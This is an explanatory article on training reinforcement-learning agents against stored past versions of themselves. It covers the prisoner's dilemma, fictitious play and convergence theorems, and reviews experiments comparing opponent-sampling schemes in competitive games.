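# Training against past versions: opponent buffers in self-play and in social dilemmas

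## Self-play, social dilemmas and the opponent buffer

Self-play trains an agent to play a game by giving it copies of itself as opponents. Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*, trace the idea back more than half a century, to a checkers program in which both sides judged positions with the same function and improved it as they played. Later programs reached expert level at backgammon this way, and AlphaGo combined self-play with records of expert moves to beat the world champion at Go. Self-play is attractive because nobody has to supply an opponent, and the agent always has one of about its own strength, even as it improves.

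A training program can also save copies of the agent from time to time and bring them back later as opponents. Researchers do this in competitive games because an agent that trains only against its latest version tends to lose the ability to beat earlier ones. Some have since applied the technique to social dilemmas, games in which each player gains by acting selfishly but everyone does worse if everyone does so. Self-play goes wrong in different ways in these games, and it is less obvious that old versions help.

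### Policies, rewards and checkpoints

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation it can observe. In most current work a neural network computes those probabilities, so the network's parameters fully determine the policy. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters at one point in training. If it is loaded thousands of updates later, it plays exactly as the agent did at that point.

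In *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024) define self-play to include training against both current copies and past versions of the agent. They call it "vanilla self-play" when the agent plays only against its latest version.

Most reinforcement learning methods assume a stationary environment, but in self-play the opponent is part of the environment and changes with every update. A naive learner maximises its own reward and treats the other player as a fixed part of the world. Hernandez and colleagues point out that this assumption is true against a frozen checkpoint, at least for the length of a game. It fails over a whole run, because the collection of checkpoints keeps growing and so the mix of opponents keeps changing.

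### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeatedly

The standard small model of a social dilemma is the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation usually get the credit for discovering it; in 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first:

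| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection is therefore better either way, and two players who reason like this get 1 each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Other papers use other numbers, but the order of the four payoffs is always the same.

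In the iterated prisoner's dilemma (IPD), the same two players meet for many rounds, so each can respond to the other's earlier moves. Each player tries to maximise a discounted total, in which a reward t rounds in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. John Nash, in comments on Flood and Dresher's work, also interpreted discounting as a chance that the game ends after each round. A discount factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round.

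The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. According to *Background to Axelrod’s Tournament* in the Axelrod documentation, it won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised. Axelrod (2000) uses the "shadow of the future" to explain how cooperation is possible: even selfish players have a reason to build up reciprocity if they do not know when the game will end.

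Some arithmetic shows how strong the reason is. With γ = 0.9 and no fixed end, the row strategy collects these totals:

| | Against always cooperate | Against always defect | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 10 | 14 |
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 9 | 30 |

Tit-for-tat loses one point to a constant defector, the price of trusting it in the first round. A constant defector who meets tit-for-tat gets 14 where cooperation would have brought 30. With these payoffs steady cooperation is the best reply to tit-for-tat as long as γ is at least two thirds. (Real training runs are shorter. Piche and colleagues play ten rounds, and report that fixed and random lengths made no difference in practice, although in theory a known last round invites defection.)

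A policy for this game can be very small. In one experiment, *LOQA* (Aghajohari, Duque et al., 2024) uses an agent with five adjustable numbers, which set its probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. A checkpoint of this agent is therefore a list of five numbers. The five probabilities are all 1 for an agent that always cooperates and all 0 for one that always defects. For tit-for-tat, they are 1 except after the two outcomes in which the other player defected, where they are 0.

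### How an opponent buffer works

The opponent buffer is the store of checkpoints from which a training program draws opponents. It is also called an opponent pool, an agent buffer or an agent replay buffer, and Hernandez and colleagues call it a "menagerie".

1. Start with an untrained or pretrained agent and put a first copy of it in the buffer.
2. Before a game, choose the opponent at random. With probability 1 − ρ it is the current agent, and with probability ρ, the mixing probability, it is a checkpoint from the buffer.
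3. Play the game and record the current agent's moves and rewards.
4. After a batch of games, update the current agent's parameters. Leave every checkpoint as it is.
5. After every n updates, save a new copy. If the buffer now exceeds its capacity, discard a copy, for instance the oldest.

The random choice in step 2 comes from Piche and colleagues, who set ρ to 0.5 and present it as a way to trade recency against stability. In earlier work in the same line, *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) set the current agent's share to zero in the IPD (ρ = 1), so every opponent came from the buffer. They saved a copy of the agent after every update and kept up to 10,000. Both groups used the buffer alongside opponent shaping, which is learning that accounts for how one's own play changes what the other player learns.

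How much of an agent's history a buffer holds depends on both the saving interval and the capacity. Aghajohari and colleagues also allowed 10,000 copies, but for the Coin Game, a grid-world relative of the IPD, they saved one every 10 updates and stopped at update 6,000. This produced only about 600 checkpoints, so the buffer never filled and kept every one.

Training methods also differ in how often they draw a new opponent from the buffer. *Improving Fictitious Play Reinforcement Learning with Expanding Models* (Qin, Pang and Yu, 2019) draws one for each game. According to the paper, AlphaGo added a copy of itself to its pool every 500 iterations and kept the same opponent for a whole batch of games. Drawing per game bases each update on a sample of the buffer rather than on one old version and its quirks.

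Storing past versions is rarely a problem for small networks, but it would be for a language model with billions of parameters. Piche and colleagues avoid this problem by training only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to a fixed model, so each checkpoint is one adapter.

### Full history or a recent window

Suppose the buffer holds K checkpoints, numbered from the oldest (1) to the newest (K). The distribution of opponents is

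P(current agent) = 1 − ρ

P(checkpoint k) = ρ · q(k), where q(1) + … + q(K) = 1.

Uniform sampling over the full history sets q(k) = 1/K for every checkpoint. A recent window of size W sets q(k) = 1/W for the newest W checkpoints and 0 for the rest. Zhang and colleagues describe a window that is a fraction of the history. A parameter δ cuts off the oldest part, with δ = 0 keeping everything and δ = 1 keeping only the latest copy.

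With ρ = 0.5 and a copy saved every 10 updates, the buffer holds 100 checkpoints after 1,000 updates. Under full-history sampling, each checkpoint gets 0.5 per cent of the games, and the average stored opponent is 495 updates old. With a window of 20, each checkpoint in the window gets 2.5 per cent, the average age is 95 updates, and everything from the first 800 updates has gone. At 5,000 updates, the window's shares and average age are the same, but the full history has grown to 500 checkpoints with 0.1 per cent each, and the average opponent is almost 2,500 updates old. So even with a fixed ρ, full-history sampling gives the current agent increasingly unfamiliar opponents as training goes on.

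Hernandez and colleagues noticed that uniform sampling favours early checkpoints over the course of a run, because they have been available for longer. If the agent plays 100 games against stored opponents in each saving interval, and the run lasts 500 intervals, the first checkpoint plays about 679 games, the 250th plays about 70, and the last has about a one-in-five chance of playing a single game. Hernandez and colleagues worried that this would spend training time on checkpoints that play almost at random, and proposed a rule that weights later checkpoints more heavily. In competitive games, though, keeping the early checkpoints can help, because play against the average of all past versions can converge where play against only the latest version cycles.

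### A buffer of agents and a buffer of experience

In reinforcement learning, a "replay buffer" is usually a store of past experience (situations, moves and rewards) that the algorithm learns from more than once. Aghajohari and colleagues took their inspiration and the name from this, but stored agents instead of experience.

Unlike a stored record, a stored agent can play new games. If the current agent tries cooperating after a long spell of defection, an old checkpoint will respond to that change. A record contains only past opponents' responses to past moves. It can make learning steadier and more efficient, but it cannot show how an opponent would have responded to a move the agent didn't make.

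An algorithm can store past samples, past agents, or both. Zhang and colleagues describe a form of vanilla self-play that keeps old samples, but the agent plays only against its latest version. Duque and colleagues used a buffer of agents for the IPD, but for a negotiation game they list a buffer of 100,000 entries of recorded play, mixed with fresh data at a ratio of 0.05. Their negotiation results are therefore not evidence about training against past versions, even though they use the term "replay buffer" for both games.

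### Two ways to collapse

In a competitive game, strategy collapse means that an agent's play narrows to whatever beats the latest version of itself. Social dilemmas have two opposite forms of collapse.

One is the collapse to constant defection, which is common among naive learners because defecting earns more reward against any partner who does not respond to it. Duque and colleagues saw it in their negotiation game, where agents trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, bid high for every item and earned little against each other. Piche and colleagues found the same drift in language models, even though every model they tried in the IPD began with rewards above those of mutual defection.

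The opposite collapse, to unconditional cooperation, is easier to miss because the scores look excellent. In the table above, two agents that always cooperate earn 30 each, the same as two tit-for-tat players. As long as nobody defects, the two strategies make identical moves, and three of the five numbers in the small policy are never used, so the reward does nothing to keep them at their current values. In a larger network, where all responses share the same parameters, updates made for other reasons can change how the agent would respond to defection.

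Occasional mistakes don't necessarily help. Suppose one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident. If the other retaliates, the two fall into alternating defections, and the retaliator collects about 26.3 from then on. It would have collected 30 by letting the defection pass, so an agent that follows its own reward against a partner like itself loses by punishing.

Aghajohari and colleagues report something similar. Their five-number agent learned a policy close to tit-for-tat, but after a while the games became uniformly cooperative and the agent grew less likely to retaliate after a defection. They ran no experiment to isolate the cause. The opponent buffer was switched off in that run, so it shows that the problem can arise in plain self-play, but not whether a buffer fixes it.

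Agents can also come to cooperate unconditionally without ever having learned to retaliate. Duque and colleagues trained PPO agents on the sum of both players' rewards, which gave them no reason to punish anyone. These agents did well with each other, but ordinary PPO agents exploited them.

Whether a stored checkpoint counteracts either collapse depends on how it plays. A checkpoint that defects keeps retaliation in use, because tit-for-tat scores 9 against it and unconditional cooperation scores 0. A checkpoint that plays tit-for-tat encourages cooperation, because a constant cooperator scores 30 against it and a constant defector scores 14. But against an untrained network that cooperates half the time, whatever its partner does, a constant defector scores 30 and a constant cooperator 15. Over a run, full-history sampling picks these early networks more often than later ones, and playing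 against them trains a naive learner to defect.

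## Rock-paper-scissors and the cycling of strategies

Rock-paper-scissors is a simple game in which training against only the latest version makes no lasting progress. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so the game is zero-sum, meaning one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose an agent starts by always playing rock, and each new version is the best reply to the one before. The second version plays paper, the third scissors and the fourth rock, and the cycle repeats forever.

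Every version beats its predecessor in every game, but version 3 (scissors) loses every game to version 1 (rock), and version 4 (rock again) loses every game to version 2 (paper). The strategies repeat every three versions. A researcher who compared each version only with its predecessor would mistake this cycle for steady progress.

### Fictitious play

In 1951 George Brown published a procedure called fictitious play, in which each player responds to the opponent's whole history instead of only their latest strategy. In every round, each player counts how often the opponent has made each move so far and plays the best reply to those frequencies. Berger (2007), in *Brown’s Original Fictitious Play*, points out that Brown's players updated in turn, while in almost all later work they update at the same time, as in the example below.

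Two copies of an agent with the same history always choose the same move, so one tally of past moves is enough for both. A move's score is its total payoff against the moves in that tally, so rock's score is the number of past scissors minus the number of past papers. The players start with rock, and if two moves tie for the best score, they switch to the one they did not just play.

| Round | Past rock / paper / scissors | Scores of rock, paper, scissors | Move | Shares afterwards (%) |
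|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0, 0, 0 | Rock | 100 / 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0, 1, −1 | Paper | 50 / 50 / 0 |
| 3 | 1 / 1 / 0 | −1, 1, 0 | Paper | 33 / 67 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 / 2 / 0 | −2, 1, 1 | Scissors | 25 / 50 / 25 |
| 5 | 1 / 2 / 1 | −1, 0, 1 | Scissors | 20 / 40 / 40 |
| 6 | 1 / 2 / 2 | 0, −1, 1 | Scissors | 17 / 33 / 50 |
| 7 | 1 / 2 / 3 | 1, −2, 1 | Rock | 29 / 29 / 43 |
| 8 | 2 / 2 / 3 | 1, −1, 0 | Rock | 38 / 25 / 38 |
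| 9 | 3 / 2 / 3 | 1, 0, −1 | Rock | 44 / 22 / 33 |
| 10 | 4 / 2 / 3 | 1, 1, −2 | Paper | 40 / 30 / 30 |

The most common move makes up 67 per cent of the history after three rounds, 50 per cent after six and 44 per cent after nine. The runs of three continue, and after 300 rounds the most common move has been played 101 times, or 33.7 per cent of the total.

The tie-breaking rule greatly affects the speed of convergence. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) gives the exact sequence when ties go to rock first, then paper, then scissors: one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks, and so on, with each run two rounds longer than the last. After ten rounds the counts are 2, 3 and 5, still far from equal. After 9k² rounds they are 3k² − 2k, 3k² and 3k² + 2k, so the shares approach a third each as k grows. The counts are 280, 300 and 320 after 900 rounds,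 and after 90,000 rounds every share is within a quarter of a percentage point of a third.

The distance between each move's average frequency and one third shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. In *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025) proved a bound of this order on how much an opponent could win per round against the average strategy, under any tie-breaking rule. The result also covers versions of the game with more moves or unequal stakes, as long as both players start alike.

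In plain rock-paper-scissors, fictitious play and latest-only play both use each move a third of the time in the long run, but only because the game is symmetric. Suppose a win with rock is instead worth 2 points, and the loser loses 2. The best replies are the same as before, so latest-only play still cycles and still averages a third each. An opponent who always plays rock now wins an average of a third of a point per round against it. The equilibrium of this game is 25 per cent rock, 50 per cent paper and 25 per cent scissors, and the averages of fictitious play converge to it.

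### Robinson's theorem

Robinson (1951), in *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, proved that this works in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, as Brown had conjectured. Such a game has a value v, the average payoff that player 1 can guarantee and that player 2 can hold player 1 to. (In rock-paper-scissors it is 0.) Write u(x, y) for player 1's expected payoff, and x̄ₜ and ȳₜ for the two players' average strategies after t rounds. The theorem states that, as t grows,

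max over x of u(x, ȳₜ) → v, and min over y of u(x̄ₜ, y) → v.

In the limit, even the best reply to either player's average strategy gains nothing beyond the value of the game. This holds wherever play starts, however players break ties, and whether they move together or in turn.

The proof is by induction on the size of the game. If every move was a best reply at some point in a long block of rounds, the scores cannot have drifted far apart, which limits how exploitable the averages are at the end of the block. If some move was never a best reply during the block, the players were in effect playing a smaller game without that move. The theorem already holds for the smaller game, so the exploitable amount grew only slowly. In both cases the total exploitable amount grows more slowly than t, so the amount per round goes to zero.

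In games with many equilibria, the average strategies approach the set of equilibria but may wander within it, and *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* (2026) gives games in which no tie-breaking rule prevents this. Convergence can also be extremely slow. Wang constructed a ten-move game with a rate of only t^(−1/3), a counterexample to Samuel Karlin's 1959 conjecture that the 1/√t rate holds in all zero-sum games.

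In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) built, for every whole number k from 2 upwards, a game with (k + 1)² − 5 moves in which fictitious play converges at a rate of t^(−1/k). Making the averages ten times harder to exploit takes about 100 times as many rounds in rock-paper-scissors, and about 10,000 times as many in their 20-move game (k = 4). They designed these games to be slow, so ordinary games may well converge faster. But a researcher can't use Robinson's theorem to work out how much history is enough.

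### From fictitious play to a buffer

An opponent buffer approximates fictitious play because expected payoffs average in a simple way. Under uniform sampling from K checkpoints π₁ to π_K, the expected reward of a policy π is

(1/K) · [u(π, π₁) + … + u(π, π_K)],

which is exactly its payoff against the historical average. An agent that maximises reward against random checkpoints is therefore looking for the best reply to that average, and nobody has to calculate the average itself. Qin and colleagues add a policy to the pool each time it has trained to beat the current opponent, and observe that this tracks Brown's procedure. Zhang and colleagues classify uniform sampling over all past versions as "fictitious self-play".

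The match requires the full history and ρ = 1. Robinson's theorem doesn't cover a recent window or a lower ρ.

Training against a full, uniformly sampled buffer still differs from fictitious play because neural networks learn only approximate best replies. A checkpoint saved after a fixed number of updates has usually not yet reached a best reply. Qin and colleagues add that a network needs a great many games to learn to beat a whole pool, and that training against a new opponent can erase its reply to an old one because each update changes all of its weights. They address this by adding a new sub-network for each new opponent, freezing the existing ones, and training a selector that chooses among the sub-networks at every point in the game.

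I think the more serious loss is at the end of training, because the final agent is not the historical average.

After 900 rounds under Wang's tie-breaking rule, the average strategy plays rock, paper and scissors close to a third of the time each, but the next 61 moves are all rock. An opponent who faced only the latest version would win all 61 games by playing paper.

To play the average of its past strategies, a program can keep all the checkpoints and draw one at random for each game, or it can train a separate network to imitate the average. Neural fictitious self-play, which Johannes Heinrich and David Silver introduced in 2016, uses the second method. One network learns best replies by reinforcement learning, and another learns from a record of the first network's best-reply moves to reproduce their long-run frequencies. A program that uses the buffer only to supply opponents, and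 keeps only the last network, cannot play the average.

### Transitive and cyclic strength

Self-play against only the latest version often works because many games are less circular than rock-paper-scissors. Zhang and colleagues call a game transitive if strategy A beats C whenever A beats B and B beats C. In such a game, the strategies form a ranking, and a version that beats its predecessor also beats everything its predecessor beat.

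Most games combine the two kinds of strength. In a symmetric zero-sum game with finitely many strategies, the payoff of strategy i against strategy j splits into

u(i, j) = fᵢ − fⱼ + cᵢⱼ,

where fᵢ is the average payoff of i against all strategies. The difference fᵢ − fⱼ is the transitive part and works like a gap between two skill ratings. The remainder cᵢⱼ is the cyclic part, which averages to zero for every strategy. In rock-paper-scissors all the ratings are zero and only the cyclic part is left.

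A made-up example shows how the balance between skill and style can shift during training. Suppose there are three styles that beat one another as in rock-paper-scissors, and having the winning style is worth 1 point. Each new version gains d points of skill and switches to the style that beats its predecessor's. It then scores d + 1 against the previous version and 2d − 1 against the one before that. While d is above one half, each new version beats all earlier ones, so a buffer seems unnecessary. If improvement slows and d falls below one half, the new version loses to the one two steps back, even though it still beats the one just before it.

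If the cyclic part of a game is large, building a varied population makes more sense than looking for a single best agent. According to Zhang and colleagues, David Balduzzi and colleagues took this approach in 2019, using a "gamescape", their term for a geometric picture of a game. One of their algorithms trains each new agent against the opponents it beats or ties with and ignores those it loses to.

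### Shapley's counterexample

Robinson's theorem needs the game to be zero-sum. In a general-sum game, the two payoffs can add up to different totals in different outcomes, so the players can have some interests in common. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley, in *Some Topics in Two-Person Games*, gave a general-sum game with three moves each in which fictitious play never converges. The row player's payoff comes first:

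| | Column plays 1 | Column plays 2 | Column plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row plays 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Row plays 2 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The row player gets a point for matching the column player's move. The column player gets a point for answering 1 with 3, 3 with 2, or 2 with 1. They compete over who gets the point, but both do badly in the other three outcomes, where nobody gets one. In the only equilibrium, each player plays each move a third of the time.

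When fictitious play starts with both players choosing 1, the column player soon does better with 3 and switches, and the row player follows. The column player then moves on to 2, and the row player follows again. With the row player's move first, the pairs of moves run 11, 13, 33, 32, 22, 21 and back to 11. If players change moves only when another is strictly better, the first seven runs last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19 and 29 rounds.

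In Shapley's game, the growth of the runs prevents convergence. Each run is eventually about 1.47 times as long as the one before, so the latest run makes up almost a third of all rounds played, however long play continues. Shapley's coordinates for the limiting cycle imply that the row player's most common move repeatedly climbs to about 59 per cent of the history before another overtakes it. In rock-paper-scissors under Wang's rule, by contrast, each run is only two rounds longer than the last, so any single run becomes a negligible part of the history.

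Shapley proved that the same failure occurs in a class of games with similarly ordered payoffs, whatever the tie-breaking rule and whether players move simultaneously or in turn. Krishna and Sjöström (1998), in *On the Convergence of Fictitious Play*, later showed that in non-zero-sum games the procedure cannot, in general, converge cyclically to an equilibrium in which both players mix more than two moves.

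Remembering every past move can be a handicap. In *On the Nonconvergence of Fictitious Play in Coordination Games*, Foster and Young found coordination games where fictitious play fails, but players eventually coordinate if they forget old moves and occasionally make random ones. For such games, a recent window with some exploration has more theoretical support than a full history.

Social dilemmas are also general-sum, since the two payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma table above add up to 6, 5 or 2. The zero-sum guarantee therefore gives no reason to expect a buffer to make learning converge in these games. Convergence wouldn't necessarily help either. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, fictitious play settles immediately on mutual defection, because defecting is the best reply to any history.

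## Tests of different opponent mixtures in competitive games

In zero-sum games, the theory of fictitious play favours training against the full history of past versions, but it assumes exact best replies and unlimited rounds. A neural network trains on a limited number of games, so every game against an old version replaces one against the current version. Several researchers have tested whether this is worthwhile by changing the mix of opponents while keeping the game the same, and their results conflict.

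### Sumo with two bodies

Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, trained simulated sumo wrestlers. Each tries to knock the other down or push it out of a round arena. The winner gains 1,000 points and the loser loses 1,000. In a draw, both lose 1,000, so the game is not strictly zero-sum. Each wrestler was either a four-legged "ant" with 8 powered joints or a humanoid with 17.

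They excluded the oldest part of the history, a share δ, and drew opponents uniformly from the rest. They tested δ = 0 (the full history), 0.5 (the newer half), 0.8 (the newest fifth) and 1 (only the latest version). For any δ below 1, almost every opponent is a stored version (ρ is close to 1), so the experiment mainly compares opponents of different ages.

For each body, they trained four agents, one per setting, and played them against each other. An agent's strength fluctuates during training, so they compared each pair at 30 points, 100 iterations apart, starting after iteration 3,000. At each point they played 800 games between agents with the same amount of training. The tables give the row agent's results as percentages, and draws make up the rest.

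| Humanoid | Wins against δ = 1 | Against 0.8 | Against 0.5 | Against 0 | Average wins | Average losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 1 (latest only) | – | 26 | 13 | 37 | 25 | 53 |
| δ = 0.8 | 46 | – | 22 | 52 | 40 | 40 |
| δ = 0.5 | 59 | 58 | – | 73 | 63 | 17 |
| δ = 0 (full history) | 55 | 36 | 16 | – | 35 | 54 |

| Ant | Wins against δ = 1 | Against 0.8 | Against 0.5 | Against 0 | Average wins | Average losses |
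|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 1 (latest only) | – | 37 | 35 | 29 | 34 | 41 |
| δ = 0.8 | 36 | – | 38 | 33 | 36 | 42 |
| δ = 0.5 | 36 | 39 | – | 33 | 36 | 41 |
| δ = 0 (full history) | 51 | 49 | 49 | – | 50 | 32 |

Training against only the latest version produced the fewest wins for both the humanoid and the ant. The humanoid did best when its opponents were drawn from the newer half of past versions, and the ant did best when they were drawn from all of them.

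Bansal and colleagues suggest that this comes from how the two bodies behave before they have learned anything. An ant that moves at random is still a reasonable opponent in a small arena, but a humanoid that moves at random can't stand up and loses within a few steps. During the first 500 iterations, the wrestlers received a gradually shrinking reward for staying upright and near the centre. At iteration 3,000, an agent with δ = 0 still plays one game in six against versions from those first 500 iterations, while an agent with δ = 0.5 plays none. The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it directly, for instance by removing only the humanoids that could not stand.

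The evidence against latest-only training is also weaker than the win rates suggest. The full-history humanoid lost about as many of its games as the latest-only humanoid (54 per cent against 53 per cent) and mainly drew less often. Among the ants, only the full-history agent stands out, and the other three are within two points of one another. Each pair played 24,000 games, so luck in the matches had little effect on the results, but a single training run per setting can still turn out well or badly by chance. Bansal and colleagues note that different seeds often led to somewhat different behaviour.

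Latest-only training failed more clearly in a race between two ants with separate policies. One ant became much better early on, and the other never recovered. Training against random old versions of the opponent made learning more stable. This kind of imbalance can't arise when one policy plays both sides, so the result applies to rivals that learn separately.

### A broader pool in badminton

A newer experiment with more runs also supports using older opponents. In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) trained agents in a badminton simulator, where they choose each shot and where to move afterwards. For the first 3 million steps, the agents played against six checkpoints, sampled with a strong preference for recent ones, and against a hand-written opponent 5 per cent of the time. Ding then compared keeping this mixture with switching to a broader pool, in which 70 per cent of opponents came from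 older checkpoints, weighted towards the later ones.

Across five seeds, the agents that kept to recent opponents stopped improving at about 3 million steps, while those with the broader pool improved until 5 or 6 million. Results varied a good deal between seeds. The switch also doubled the share of hand-written opponents to 10 per cent, so older checkpoints may not account for all of the difference. Ding also rated the agents by their games against a fixed pool of saved checkpoints, the kind of opponent that the broader pool prepares an agent for.

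### Big 2 and LaserTag

Training against past versions made the results worse in Big 2, a card game in which four players, who can't see each other's hands, try to get rid of their cards first. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2*, Patwa (2026) trained agents with PPO and with Monte Carlo Q, which learns to predict the final score after each possible play. The agents trained against the current policy, a mixture of the current policy and up to 20 checkpoints, or a hand-written strategy called Smart.

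Patwa then tested each agent against three fixed opponents. Random picks any legal play, Greedy always plays its weakest legal combination, and Smart follows more careful rules about which cards to keep. Each game has four players, so an agent only as strong as its opponents would win 25 per cent of games.

| Method and training opponents | Wins against Random (%) | Against Greedy (%) | Against Smart (%) |
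|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, current policy | 90.1 | 64.8 | 43.5 |
| PPO, checkpoints | 88.7 | 61.6 | 40.6 |
| PPO, Smart only | 83.9 | 55.4 | 37.8 |
| Monte Carlo Q, current policy | 80.5 | 50.2 | 32.5 |
| Monte Carlo Q, checkpoints | 75.4 | 44.1 | 28.8 |
| Monte Carlo Q, Smart only | 77.9 | 46.7 | 29.9 |

Current-policy self-play did best in every column, even against Smart, where training against Smart itself might be expected to help. But each row comes from one seed, and each figure comes from 1,000 test games. With that many games, chance alone can produce gaps of about 3 points against Random and 4 against Greedy and Smart, so none of the differences between PPO with and without checkpoints is conclusive by itself. With Monte Carlo Q, the gaps against Random and Greedy are too large for chance in the test games to explain, though another seed might still change them.

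The amount of training data also differed. The algorithm learns from all four seats when the current policy controls them, but when checkpoints fill some seats, it learns only from the others, which may provide as little as a quarter of the data per game. Patwa kept the number of games equal (5,000 batches of 64), so the agents trained against checkpoints may have done worse partly because they had fewer moves to learn from.

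Sullivan, Pégoud and colleagues (2024), in *Syllabus*, tested three methods in LaserTag, a two-player shooting game on a grid. They found no difference between training against only the latest version, sampling uniformly from past versions, and sampling weighted by the current agent's win rate against each version. The computing time they report corresponds to 15 runs, which would be five per method. Each run lasted 4,000 updates, or about 65.5 million steps.

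This was a weak test of opponent buffers. Sullivan and colleagues saved a copy of the agent only every 800 updates, so the buffer held just a few old versions even near the end of training. The only test opponent was a fixed random agent, which an agent can beat without remembering how to beat its former selves. They say that training may need to run longer before old opponents show any benefit.

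### Coverage against learning signal

Patwa attributes the Big 2 result to old checkpoints making mistakes that the current agent has already learned to exploit. Games against them expose the agent to a wider range of situations, but it learns little that is new. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar criticism of uniform sampling and adds that some past opponents are too strong to learn from. This can happen when the two sides have different roles and learn separately.

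The Syllabus library includes a rule for choosing training tasks that weights each task by p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. In a game that the agent either wins or loses, this weight is also the variance of the result. The weight is 0.25 for an even match, 0.0475 if the agent wins 95 per cent of the time, and 0.0099 if it wins 99 per cent. As a rough estimate, then, a game against an opponent the agent beats 99 per cent of the time provides about 4 per cent as much training signal as an even game.

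Suppose half of an agent's games are against stored checkpoints. It beats nine tenths of them 95 per cent of the time, but has forgotten how to play against the rest and beats those only 20 per cent of the time. The average signal per game is then

0.5 × 0.25 + 0.45 × 0.0475 + 0.05 × 0.16 ≈ 0.154,

or about 62 per cent of what the agent would get by playing only its current self. In return for the lost 38 per cent, one game in twenty is against an opponent it has forgotten how to beat. Latest-only training would never show it that weakness. The easy games are not entirely wasted either, since they keep the old responses in use.

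The value of this exchange depends on how much the agent forgets and how much it can still learn from playing its current self. This would explain much of the pattern in these experiments. An agent learns almost nothing from humanoids that fall over by themselves, but it can learn from untrained ants because they still resist. In a short Big 2 run, the agent probably still has plenty to learn from its current policy. Ding's badminton agents had stopped improving against recent opponents by the time the broader pool began to help.

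In *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave the newest checkpoint 60 to 80 per cent of the games and divided the rest equally among all older ones. They trained ants, robot arms and humanoid robots in four competitive games, including ant sumo, and played the final agents against checkpoints from throughout training. Averaged over three runs, the final agents won or drew more than half of their games against every checkpoint, which is good evidence that they had not forgotten much. But Rho and colleagues did not train a latest-only agent for comparison, so training against older checkpoints may not be the reason.

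The share of games given to very old versions may matter more than the share given to the newest. Hernandez and colleagues tested a rule that favours later checkpoints by weighting each one by the inverse square of its age. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, the agent cycled much as it did when trained only against the latest version. In a large buffer, the rule gives the newest checkpoint about 61 per cent of the games, similar to the share that Rho and colleagues gave it, but all checkpoints older than the newest ten get only about 6 per cent in total. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that the rule may overcorrect for the bias towards early versions.

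### Different measures, different winners

The same study also shows how much the choice of measure matters. Hernandez and colleagues used matches of ten rounds, in which agents could remember the last three. They saved 100 checkpoints from each training method and first compared each checkpoint with all the others from the same run.

Latest-only training produced the expected cycle of wins and losses against older versions. Agents trained against the newer half of the history usually beat the versions in that half and lost to those just outside it. Full-history training came close to the ideal, with each version beating most of its predecessors. These results come from one run per method and only 30 games per pair, so a single win rate could easily be off by 15 points or more, but the overall patterns are clear.

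They then compared the methods by a second measure, relative population performance, which treats all the checkpoints from one method as one player's available moves and all those from another method as a second player's. The score is the value of this larger game when both players mix their checkpoints as well as possible. By this measure, all the methods performed nearly equally well, and latest-only training scored slightly higher than full history.

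Hernandez and colleagues suggest that this is because latest-only training quickly passes through always playing rock, always playing paper and always playing scissors. In a single round, an equal mixture of these three strategies breaks even on average against any opponent, so a population that contains them can't score below zero, however badly its latest member plays. Over ten rounds, an opponent can notice a constant move and respond, so the guarantee no longer holds exactly. A method can score well on this measure because it produced useful strategies at some point, even if the agent later forgot them. The comparison between checkpoints is more informative for anyone who plans to use only the final network.

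In a fighting game, the same agents looked different on each of three measures. McDonald, Tsang and Kerr (2026), in *FootsiesGym*, compared ordinary PPO self-play with a version that played 20 per cent of its games against saved checkpoints, mostly ones it was losing to. One of their two ordinary PPO versions differed from this one only in its opponents, so the comparison between those two is unusually clean. They trained five seeds of each version for 25 million steps.

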